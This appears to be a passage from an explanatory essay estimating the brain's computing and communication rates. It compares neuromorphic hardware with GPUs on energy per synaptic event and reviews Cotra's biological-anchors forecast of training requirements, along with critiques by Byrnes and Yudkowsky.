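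The limit also affects how to read some of the higher estimates. The seven-layer network that imitates one cortical neuron would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a whole brain. In ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, that many operations would erase at least 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than is possible on 20 watts. The brain must therefore get the same results in some other way. Simulations at the level of small molecules need about 10^25 FLOP/s, which is far above the limit but doesn't contradict it, because they calculate what the brain's chemistry does by itself.

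### Counting messages

The communication method starts from the signals neurons send each other. Graph 500, a common test for supercomputers, shows how fast a computer can move information around. The computer searches a large random network by following links, called edges, from node to node, and its score is the number of traversed edges per second (TEPS).

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats neurons as the nodes, synapses as the edges and each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversal:

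(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The fastest machine on the test in 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the bottom of this range. At the prices of the time, matching the brain would have cost between $4,700 and $170,000 per hour.

Communication matters because the number of connections in a computer tends to grow faster than the number of processors, and because the brain devotes a good deal of its energy and volume to axons. The figure also has a fairly direct use, since a computer that simulates every neuron's spikes and connections has to deliver about that many messages per second, whatever arithmetic it does when they arrive.

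The comparison with Graph 500 is looser. The test's networks have up to 2 × 10^12 nodes with about 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with thousands of links each. AI Impacts expects this to make little difference, since search time depends mostly on the number of links. If most of the brain's links are local, its traffic may be easier to handle than a random network's. But counting traversals omits everything that happens inside a neuron and assumes that a spike carries no more information than one traversal. A spike's exact timing might carry more, although doubling the number of distinguishable moments adds only one bit.

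To convert TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found a median ratio of 1.9 billion TEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, its TEPS would correspond to about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether it does, and Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and did not check its estimates.

The assumption is doubtful because the ratio, about 530 FLOP per edge traversed, reflects what engineers chose to build. They gave supercomputers plenty of arithmetic capacity because customers wanted it for physical simulations, and nothing suggests that the brain evolved the same ratio. The ratio also changes over time, because chipmakers have improved arithmetic faster than the links between chips. If TEPS kept pace with the links, then at the growth rates given earlier, the ratio and the resulting estimate for an unchanged brain would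 both roughly double every two years.

Only the final step of this method is independent of estimates based on computation, although AI Impacts describes the method as relatively independent. To get its TEPS figure, AI Impacts multiplies the number of synapses by their firing rate, as Carlsmith does to count synaptic events, and the two ranges are nearly the same. Carlsmith then allows 1 to 100 FLOP per event for synaptic transmission, while AI Impacts uses a ratio of about 530 taken from supercomputers. If neurons fire ten times less often than both estimates assume, both fall by a factor of ten, so their agreement can't confirm the firing rate or the number of synapses.

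## Does neuromorphic hardware lower the requirement?

A brain that handles 10^14 synaptic events per second on 20 watts uses 0.2 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per event, including the energy it spends on upkeep. Designers of neuromorphic chips hope to get closer to that figure by copying parts of the brain's layout.

### How the chips work

In a typical digital neuromorphic chip, the neurons are numbers in memory. The chip has many small cores, and each core's own memory holds the voltages of its neurons and the weights of the synapses that lead to them. A spike passes through the chip like this:

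1. A packet reaches a core. It carries little more than the address of the neuron that fired.
2. The core looks up that neuron's synapses in its own memory.
3. It adds each synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron.
4. It lets the voltages leak a little and compares them with the threshold.
5. If a neuron has reached the threshold, the core resets it and sends out a packet with its address. The chip's network delivers this to every core that holds one of its targets.

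If a neuron stays silent, its synapses cause no look-ups, additions or traffic. The weights also travel only a short distance, which matters because memory access uses most of the energy in today's computers (Aimone, 2025, *A Theoretical Framework for Time, Space, and Energy Scaling of Neuromorphic Algorithms*). *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes a simple, entirely event-driven system. Someone flicked through a deck of cards in front of a camera whose pixels report only changes, and the system switched from recognising one symbol to the next in less than 2 milliseconds.

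In Aimone's ideal machine, every neuron and synapse has its own hardware, but real chips fall short of this. In Intel's Hala Point, 1.15 billion neurons share 140,544 cores, so each core processes about 8,200 neurons in turn. Aimone considers the inside of such a core closer to a specialised conventional processor than to a brain.

Some experimental chips multiply and add inside the memory, without digital arithmetic. They store each weight as the conductance of a small component called a memristor. When the chip applies a voltage to a memristor, the current through it equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and a shared wire adds up the currents from many memristors.

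### What a synaptic operation measures

Makers rate spiking chips in synaptic operations per second and joules per synaptic operation. One synaptic operation is the look-up and addition for one spike at one synapse, so it corresponds closely to a synaptic event in the brain. FLOP/s is a poor measure for these chips, partly because their workload depends on how many neurons fire.

No fixed rate converts synaptic operations into FLOPs. A synaptic operation equals one FLOP if it only adds a weight, but about 50 if the chip also performs all the operations Sarpeshkar counts. It can also equal less than one FLOP, because a spiking chip that runs an ordinary artificial network may need several spikes to do one multiplication and one addition.

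Even a single machine can have very different ratings. Intel rates Hala Point at over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second while drawing at most 2,600 watts, or about 7 pJ per synapse. Flaherty's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world's largest neuromorphic computing system* reports up to 20 quadrillion operations per second for the same machine, about 50 times as many. Ratings can differ this much when one counts only the operations a chip performs and the other also counts those it skips because the input is zero. Dividing a brain-based estimate in FLOP/s by either figure would therefore give a meaningless number of machines.

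### One load on two kinds of chip

Suppose a brain has 10^14 synapses and each receives one spike per second. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *DarwinWafer*, describe a machine with 64 neuromorphic chips bonded to a single silicon wafer, for which they report a measured 4.9 pJ per synaptic operation:

10^14 events per second × 4.9 × 10^−12 joules = 490 watts

This is about 25 times what the brain uses. Zhu and colleagues also rate the wafer at a peak of 64 trillion operations per second on 100 watts, or only 1.6 pJ per operation. The two energy-per-operation figures would agree if the wafer drew 100 watts while running at about a third of its peak. At 1.6 pJ per operation, the total would be about 160 watts.

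If each event took one FLOP and the data were always at hand, a single V100 GPU could do the arithmetic on its 300 watts, less than the wafer needs at 4.9 pJ. However, most of the data would be in separate memory. For each event, the program has to fetch a weight and the address of the receiving neuron, perhaps 4 bytes in all. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, gives the newer H100 a memory bandwidth of up to 3.3 terabytes per second and a power draw of hundreds of watts. Assuming 500 watts per chip:

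10^14 events per second × 4 bytes ÷ (3.3 × 10^12 bytes per second) ≈ 120 GPUs, or 60 kilowatts

This is a calculation from the chip's ratings, not a measurement, and it assumes the program uses the full bandwidth. The table shows how much the comparison depends on what one counts.

| What is counted | DarwinWafer | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone, one FLOP per event | included in the next row | 300 watts (one V100) |
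| Arithmetic and fetching the data for each event | 490 watts | 60 kilowatts (120 H100s) |
| The same, but reading every synapse every millisecond | not needed | 60 megawatts (120,000 H100s) |
| Enough chips to store 10^14 synapses, all at their usual power | 1.6 megawatts (15,600 wafers) | 2.5 megawatts (5,000 H100s) |

The neuromorphic chip's advantage is largest when activity is sparse and the GPU's program doesn't exploit the sparsity. If every neuron fired ten times as often, the wafer's power use would rise from 490 watts to 4,900, while a GPU program that reads every synapse regardless of activity would need no more power.

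The last row is much less favourable to the wafer. Each wafer's 6.4 billion synapses could handle 10,000 spikes per second each at peak speed, but here each receives only one per second, so nearly all of the wafer's processing capacity goes unused. The 15,600 wafers are needed for their memory. Together they could draw anywhere from 490 watts to 1.6 megawatts, depending on how much power an idle wafer uses.

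Lower precision helps both conventional and neuromorphic chips, since shorter numbers take less memory and less energy to move. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he uses fall below this range, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit integers approach or exceed its lower end. DarwinWafer, a neuromorphic system, uses 4.9 pJ per synaptic operation, or about 0.2 trillion operations per joule. Conventional chips can therefore look more efficient than a neuromorphic one when only arithmetic is compared. Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that treating a synaptic event as one multiplication leaves out much of what a synapse does.

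Sending spikes farther takes more energy, which a single energy figure can hide. Zhu and colleagues built on a wafer because connecting separately packaged chips through a circuit board worsens bandwidth, delay and energy use by several orders of magnitude. In Hala Point, the links between cores carry 3,500 terabytes per second in total, but the links between chips carry only 5. A brain spread over thousands of wafers would have the same problem between wafers, so each spike that left its wafer would use more than 4.9 pJ.

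### The largest systems

Intel installed Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, which contains 960 chips of the type used in DarwinWafer. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives its number of synapses.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power | Power of enough copies for 10^14 synapses |
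|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 | 2,600 watts (maximum) | 2.0 megawatts |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | 2,000 watts (typical) | 2.0 megawatts |
| DarwinWafer | 0.15 billion | 6.4 billion | about 43 | 100 watts (typical) | 1.6 megawatts |

SpiNNaker2, a larger design, grew out of Europe's Human Brain Project. Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing at scale*, a review in *Nature*, list it at 5.2 billion neurons. Its processors can run anything from detailed models of dendrites to averages over whole populations of neurons. The reviewers expected systems with more than 10 billion neurons by 2026. IBM's NorthPole also borrows from the brain, but they leave it out of their chart because it speeds up ordinary neural networks and its basic computing units are not neurons.

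Researchers have used these machines for a few kinds of work. Zhejiang University reports simulating worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains. At Sandia, James Aimone's group put a fruit fly network of 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on Intel's Loihi 2, the chip in Hala Point. In slides from 2026, Aimone claims that small wiring diagrams run 100 times faster on neuromorphic hardware, citing work still in preparation. According to *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026), his group also found that such systems did very well at random sampling. The group has also used them to solve partial differential equations.

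A chip from Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences was in the news in July 2026 for its speed (Chik 2026, *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*). Newsbeast's *Κινεζικό έξυπνο τσιπ χαρτογραφεί τον εγκέφαλο 478 φορές ταχύτερα* gives the range as 50 to 478 times faster than systems using an Nvidia A100, on the single task of reconstructing the brain's folded surface for medical use. The chip computes in memory with memristors and uses the drift in their conductance, which engineers normally treat as a defect. The task is to model the brain's shape, so the speed-up is not evidence that the chip would simulate the brain's signals faster.

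### Why neuron counts mislead

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, according to Data Center Dynamics. The machine has about 16 times as many neurons as a mouse but fewer synapses, 1.3 × 10^11 against the mouse's roughly 2 × 10^11. Since most of the computing in the brain-based estimates scales with synapses, a machine can reach a high neuron count with little computing by giving each neuron few connections. Hala Point's designers say it is not intended for neuroscientific modelling, according to All About Industries.

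Zhu and colleagues simulated a mouse brain on 32 chips. The chips have room for 75 million neurons, slightly more than a mouse has, but hold only 3.2 billion synapses, less than 2 per cent of the mouse's. The rank correlation between the connectivity of the simulated brain and that of the real one was 0.645 for the mouse, compared with 0.896 for the much smaller zebrafish brain.

Even the right number of synapses would not make a machine capable, because a chip with random weights can have as many neurons and synapses as one with useful weights. The chips' neurons are also usually simple, and Kudithipudi and colleagues question whether neurons and synapses are the right building blocks for these systems.

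### The case for gains at scale

Kudithipudi and colleagues expect neuromorphic systems to benefit from keeping memory beside computation, sending few signals, and learning locally, without passing errors back through many layers. They cite a result in which Intel's first Loihi chip did more than 1,000 times better than conventional solvers on energy multiplied by time. A machine that is about 32 times faster and uses about 32 times less energy would improve this measure about a thousandfold. They concede that engineers could achieve the same savings without imitating biology, but think that drawing on evolution's solutions would be quicker.

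Aimone, who is also an author of the *Nature* review, tries to establish which programs benefit. He treats a program as a network of neurons and synapses, and separates its size from its activity. In his model, the energy a neuromorphic machine uses is proportional to

Σ over time steps (neurons updated + synapses that carry a spike)

A conventional machine uses energy in proportion to the operations and memory accesses its program schedules. For example, a conventional program that updates a million grid points at each of 1,000 steps makes 10^9 updates. If the number of points still changing falls by 1 per cent at each step, an event-driven machine, which updates only those points, makes about 10^8. The saving grows with the number of steps. Searches through networks and repeated random sampling can benefit in similar ways.

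In an artificial network, a dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If all the inputs are active, event-driven and conventional machines both have to use every weight, so the event-driven machine saves no work. If only 1 per cent of the inputs are active, the event-driven machine uses only 10,000 weights. Conventional machines can skip zeros too, but keeping track of what to skip takes extra work.

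The theory's claim about energy is more cautious than it was in the first version. In the July 2025 abstract, as quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, energy scales with the "derivative of algorithm state", meaning how much the state changes. In the March 2026 revision, energy scales with activity, so a neuron that keeps firing at a steady rate keeps using energy. Aimone still links energy to change, but only for certain calculations on digital chips.

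Aimone finds no general saving in time or hardware. A neuromorphic machine can be fast because all its parts work at once, but a conventional machine with enough processors could do the same. The whole program also has to fit on the chips. In his 2025 slides, Aimone warns that speed takes "a lot of neurons". When thousands of neurons share a core, a step may take thousands of times longer than in the ideal machine.

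### Training, software and the competition

Spiking networks are hard to train. Gradient descent relies on measuring how a small change in a weight would change the output, but in a spiking network a small change usually has no effect on a spike and occasionally creates or removes one. Programmers can replace the abrupt jump between not spiking and spiking with a smooth curve, or train an ordinary network on GPUs and convert it to a spiking one. Neither approach gives neuromorphic chips an advantage during training. Local learning rules might, but it is not yet known whether they can produce networks that compete with the best conventional ones. Aimone is unsure whether recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in and suit the hardware better, can perform competitively while keeping their activity sparse.

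Software is another obstacle. Each type of chip has its own constraints, so a program written for one often has to be rewritten for another. Kudithipudi and colleagues compare the field with quantum computing, which attracted billions of dollars partly because theorists had proved an advantage on an important problem. Neuromorphic computing has no such proof and no benchmarks that the whole field accepts.

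Meanwhile, conventional chips keep improving. Olin-Ammentorp extrapolates that within a decade, a digital multiplication may take no more energy than a synaptic event in the brain. He also calculates that a person speaking 200 words per minute on a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word, more than any of the twelve language models he examined used on Nvidia's data-centre chips. This comparison may be unfair to the brain, which is also seeing, remembering and keeping itself alive, but he argues that this work isn't optional.

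The models' efficiency depends on batching, which means serving many requests at once so that the chip fetches each weight once for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token for a batch of b requests as

E(b) = (m × b + k) ÷ b = m + k/b

where k is the energy for loading the weights and m is the extra energy for each request. Weights that stay beside the circuits make k small, so neuromorphic hardware helps most when b is 1, as in a robot or a simulation of a single brain. In a data centre with large batches, k/b is already small and there is little left to save. Large batches do make each user wait longer.

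Memory limits both neuromorphic and conventional chips. Ordinary fast on-chip memory takes up a lot of space and has hardly shrunk in recent generations of chips, so storing more synapses requires more silicon. Assuming 4.7 bits per synapse, Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest chip in his survey holds 0.288 terabytes. Memristors could store weights more densely, but they vary from one device to the next and are difficult to combine with ordinary circuits.

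### Language models that spike

Darwin Monkey runs a "brain-inspired" version of a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Zhejiang University says it can reason, write and solve mathematical problems, but gives no test scores, speed or energy per token. The demonstration therefore shows that a language model can run on neuromorphic hardware, but not that this version performs as well as the original or uses less energy.

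The wafer's energy figure gives some idea of what a spiking language model would have to achieve. Take the earlier example of a model with 49 billion active parameters. If each parameter takes one synaptic operation per token, the wafers need

49 × 10^9 × 4.9 pJ ≈ 0.24 joules per token

A V100 needs about 0.3 joules for the arithmetic of the same token, at 10^11 FLOP and 3 pJ per FLOP, which is close to the wafers' 0.24 joules with dense activity. If only a tenth of the units fire, the wafers' figure falls to 0.024 joules. But if the model needs ten time steps per token to represent its numbers accurately, with a tenth of the units firing at each step, the figure returns to 0.24 joules. A spiking model therefore saves much energy only if it keeps the total number of spikes low without losing accuracy.

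Storage is another difficulty. In a GPU system, the parameters that a model doesn't use for a given token sit in relatively cheap memory, but on a neuromorphic machine they take up synapses. This model's active parameters alone would fill almost eight wafers.

### What changes in a forecast

Neuromorphic hardware most directly changes the energy used per event. In the example above, it has about a hundredfold advantage over a GPU for sparse work on a single network, provided that idle chips use little power. It can also change speed. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* mentions a system that runs about 10,000 times faster than biology.

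The effect on cost is less certain. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 490 watts costs about $430 a year and 1.6 megawatts about $1.4 million. Buying 15,600 wafers would add to the cost, so a forecast needs to include the price of storing a synapse as well as the energy to use it.

Neuromorphic hardware doesn't change the number of operations an algorithm needs. If reproducing a brain's signalling takes 10^14 synaptic events per second, it takes that many on any chip. An ordinary computer can simulate whatever a neuromorphic one does, with some overhead. Aimone notes that neuron-like units can solve some problems in fewer steps than ordinary logic, so the count may fall when measured in a chip's own operations. That would be a better algorithm for that chip, but it wouldn't change how many FLOP/s an ordinary computer needs.

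Someone forecasting when brain-like AI becomes affordable should therefore treat better hardware as a lower price per operation. Also lowering the estimate of the computing power needed to run the AI would count the same improvement twice.

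## How much computing would it take to train such a system?

The best-known estimate of the training requirement is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra started from Carlsmith's work on the running requirement and asked how many FLOP it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She assumed that researchers had only the algorithms of 2020, and separately estimated how quickly better algorithms and cheaper chips would make the training feasible.

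Since nobody had trained such a model, she looked to biology for amounts of computing that might be comparable. She ended up with six hypotheses and gave each a probability:

| Anchor | Quantity taken from biology | Median training requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | computing done by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | the brain's FLOP/s | 10^31 | 20% |
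| Genome | the brain's FLOP/s and the size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the brain's FLOP/s | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the brain's FLOP/s | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | | more than evolution | 10% |

The anchors' median estimates are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, so the choice of anchor matters far more than the tenfold uncertainties in the number of synapses or the firing rate.

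### From FLOP per second to a training run

The three neural-network anchors have 65 per cent of the weight. They turn a running requirement into a training requirement with one multiplication:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computing the model uses per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model takes in as much data as a person does in one second, which is about three or four words for a language model. H is the number of subjective seconds in one data point, and D is the number of data points the model needs.

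Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range. She raised it to 10^16 for the model because she expected 2020 architectures to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.

To estimate D, Cotra first needed the number of parameters, because larger networks need more data. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. A model would have to process inputs 0.1 to 10 times per second to keep up with human speech and reactions, so each parameter would account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She settled on about 30 FLOP per second per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain. She used a scaling rule in which the number of data points grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much data.

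Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was H, the effective horizon length, which is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model is learning to predict the next word, one word is enough. If it is learning how to pick up a new profession over several months, the trainer may have to wait months to judge each change. Cotra considered any value between one second and several years plausible and divided the range into three parts, with medians of 32 seconds, about 9 hours and about a year.

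Her medians imply roughly 10^14 data points, so the calculation for the medium horizon is:

10^16 FLOP per second × 3.2 × 10^4 seconds × 10^14 data points ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

Each step to a longer horizon multiplies H by 1,000 and should multiply the result by the same factor. The table's other two neural-network medians differ slightly from this pattern, apparently because Cotra rounded them to whole powers of ten.

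The case for a long horizon comes from evolution. Natural selection provided feedback about once a generation, and the results include our ability to learn difficult things over years. If a transformative model needs that ability, its training may need feedback on the same timescale. But a model may learn most of what it needs by predicting what comes next, and then need only a few long examples.

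Cotra used a simple mixture of task lengths to show how sensitive the answer is. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what is left goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on from one second up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8, but 4.4 years, about 150,000 times longer, if q is 0.2. Nobody knew what q was, or whether real skills follow such a pattern.

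### One lifetime of computing

The lifetime anchor needs no assumption about parameters or horizons. It treats growing up as the training run. Cotra allowed a billion seconds, about 32 years, for an infant to become an adult at peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

In 2020, that much computing cost about $10 million. It was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Using Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the total for a lifetime would be between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP.

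Cotra did not think researchers could match a child's efficiency, so she multiplied the figure by about 1,000 and got a median of 10^27. She had several reasons:

- Existing models needed far more experience than a person gets. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a human reader about 100 lifetimes. AlphaStar used about 10,000 lifetimes of play.
- A less efficient model costs more twice over. If it needs ten times as many FLOP per second, it probably also has more parameters and needs nearly ten times as much data.
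- When Paul Christiano compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, the inventions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. Training seemed to her more like manufacturing than like daily operation.
- Babies may start with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a model would have to learn or a programmer would have to build in.

She called the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. She also reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, so she set the probability of anything below that to zero. She then reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions at higher values. These reductions removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28 FLOP.

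Even after these corrections, she gave the anchor only 5 per cent, partly because it still implied that an ordinary technology company could have bought transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion. If she had instead spread 85 per cent evenly over the 17 orders of magnitude between 10^24 and 10^41, each would have received 5 per cent, and a band of five around the lifetime figure would have received 25 per cent.

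### The genome and the whole of evolution

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far less than is needed to specify the strengths of 10^14 synapses. Evolution therefore searched over compact instructions for building brains rather than over finished brains. The genome anchor assumes that researchers could do something similar, with a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per second but has only 7.5 × 10^8 adjustable parameters. With so few parameters, the model would need fewer data points, perhaps two billion, but each would last about five years because the instructions have to produce something that learns over a lifetime.

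Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly invent such a compact design, and she had a test. A mouse's genome is about the same size as ours, but its brain is much smaller. If this anchor were right, a model able to learn new video games within an hour should take about

10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 data points ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

or a little over $2 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build systems that learn new games so quickly and had not succeeded. Others objected to the analogy itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought the genome corresponds to the code of a learning algorithm and not to the parameters that the algorithm adjusts.

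The evolution anchor counts the computing done by every nervous system over about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Most animals are tiny. Cotra assumed 10^21 creatures alive at a time, each with the nervous system of a small worm performing 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She considered this a generous allowance. Natural populations grow as large as their food supply permits, which is probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and survival is a noisy measure of intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) re-estimated the total from thermodynamics in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* and got a somewhat lower figure.

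However, *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Cotra leaves out the computing needed to simulate the environment in which brains evolved. Storing text or running an Atari game takes almost no computing compared with the model that learns from it, but simulating a world rich enough for intelligence to evolve might take more than simulating all the brains in it. If so, 10^41 FLOP isn't a safe upper limit.

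### Turning FLOP into dates

To get from these amounts to dates, Cotra estimated how much training a project could afford each year:

affordable training = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the values she used. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years from 2025, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

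A rough version of the sum shows how this works. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so by 2025 it should have bought four times as much. Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion:

$10^9 × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP

If algorithms improve fourfold over the same five years, that run is equivalent to one of 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. After that, the three trends together multiply the affordable amount by about 2.5 each year (1.32 × 1.41 × 1.32). At that pace, it reaches 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the median for the medium horizon, in about 2044. This calculation leaves out her limits on spending and on gains from better algorithms, which could make the date somewhat later.

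Cotra used probability distributions to estimate when transformative training would become affordable. She got about an 8 per cent chance before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100, with a median of 2052. Her own median was 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance for early dates, because it left out unexpected obstacles, and understated the chance for later dates, because by then researchers would probably have found a cheaper approach than scaling up the methods of 2020.

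### Could a brain-like algorithm need less?

All of the neural-network anchors assume that the future resembles the deep learning of 2020. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, supposed instead that human intelligence depends mostly on a learning algorithm very different from a deep neural network, that people could understand this algorithm and write it down, and that they eventually will. He didn't argue for these assumptions or fully believe them. If they hold, he thought there was at least a 25 per cent chance that training would cost less than $10 million within about ten years of someone working out the algorithm.

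Most of Cotra's objections to the lifetime anchor don't apply to a machine that learns as people do. GPT-3 needed 100 lifetimes of text, but such a machine should need about as much experience as a person does. Companies can't train a system using an algorithm that nobody has discovered, so the market evidence doesn't apply either.

Byrnes also thought Cotra's factor of 1,000 counted the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into FLOP, so his figure describes what a computer needs. Multiplying it by 1,000 because human artefacts are less efficient than natural ones is like calculating how much electricity real chips would use to simulate a brain, then multiplying that by 1,000 because machines waste energy. The objection is convincing if the system runs the brain's own algorithm, since running that for a lifetime takes one lifetime of computing by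 definition. However, much of Cotra's factor reflects how badly existing algorithms learn, which Carlsmith's conversion doesn't cover, so Byrnes and Cotra disagree mainly about which algorithm the system will run.

He expected the right factor to be well below 1. For example, a simulation of a rhythm-producing circuit tracks perhaps 30 neurons and their connections, but a programmer who knows the circuit's purpose can write the rhythm as a single sine function. Someone who understood the whole algorithm could presumably make many such replacements, so training could take less computing than simulating a lifetime of brain activity.

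Training for 30 subjective years need not take 30 real years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days. At the same computing speed, 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days, or about 80 subjective seconds per real second. Reaching that speed would require the algorithm to run on many chips at once as well as AlphaStar did. Commenters on Byrnes's post thought training could be even faster if many copies had different experiences in parallel and then pooled what they had learned. Byrnes agreed that this would help but didn't know by how much, because people have to learn some things in order, such as multiplication before higher algebra.

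The weak point of the lifetime figure is that it covers one successful run and leaves out the computing needed to find the algorithm. Researchers rarely get a new method right the first time. If they needed 1,000 full-length attempts, the project would take 10^27 FLOP, the same as Cotra's median before her market adjustment. If they could test 1,000 ideas at a hundredth of full size and then do one full run, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Byrnes expected one or two full runs and many small ones, and pointed out that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models. But a run at a hundredth of full size would stop after four months of simulated childhood, so it couldn't test an ability that shows up only after years of learning.

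He also acknowledged that the algorithm might be a collection of special mechanisms that nobody can work out by reasoning. Researchers would then need an automated search through many candidate algorithms, which could use far more computing than the final training run. The evolution anchor describes the extreme case of such a search. The computing needed to develop brain-like AI therefore depends less on the brain's FLOP/s than on whether people can understand how the brain learns.

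### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, described the dispute in a review of Cotra's work (Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*). Yudkowsky argued that we know neither how the brain uses its computing nor how the first machines of human ability will use theirs, so we learn nothing by setting the two unknown quantities equal. He noted that planes don't flap their wings, and that telescopes form images by the same principle as the eye but differ from it by many orders of magnitude in every respect that matters.

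Yudkowsky also attacked the idea that algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed at a steady rate. In Alexander's account, his example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. If better algorithms halve the computing needed every 2.5 to 3.3 years, a programmer in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing as it used. But in 2006, researchers had barely begun to learn how to train networks with many layers, and Yudkowsky found it absurd that a slightly bigger computer would have made up for that.

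Cotra had allowed for part of this. She distinguished steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, and she meant her discount for the steady kind. But a forecaster can't know beforehand which kind a task needs.

A more direct reply compares human inventions with their natural counterparts. Christiano found that the inventions he examined used about 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, not counting the larger gap in manufacturing. If that pattern extends to AI, biology constrains the answer, but only to within several orders of magnitude. Individual cases can fall far outside the pattern, as Yudkowsky's telescopes do.

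One can also read the anchors as an upper limit. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the estimated date for that route is a soft upper limit on when such AI might arrive by any route. This reading fits Carlsmith's distinction between enough computing and the minimum needed. It is also consistent with much of Yudkowsky's point, because he too expected AI to arrive before Cotra's median. He thought that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better while they waited.

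Events so far have favoured Cotra's method. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) observes that AI has improved mainly through more computing and fairly predictable gains in efficiency, without the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky expected. This is evidence that computing is a good measure of progress in deep learning, but not that counting synapses, genes or worms gives the right threshold for transformative AI, which is the claim Yudkowsky disputed most.

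### Earlier forecasts and their dates

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when computers would be fast enough to run a mind. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's speed at 10^13 operations per second and expected a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. In 2020, a V100's price worked out to about $1,000 for that speed, roughly ten years sooner than he expected. In 1998, after raising his estimate to 10^14, he predicted affordable machines in the 2020s. A V100 reached that speed for $10,000 before the decade began.

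Kurzweil used a higher figure, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it around 2020. By the same measure, he was too optimistic by a factor of about 2,000. He expected machines to pass for human in conversation by 2029.

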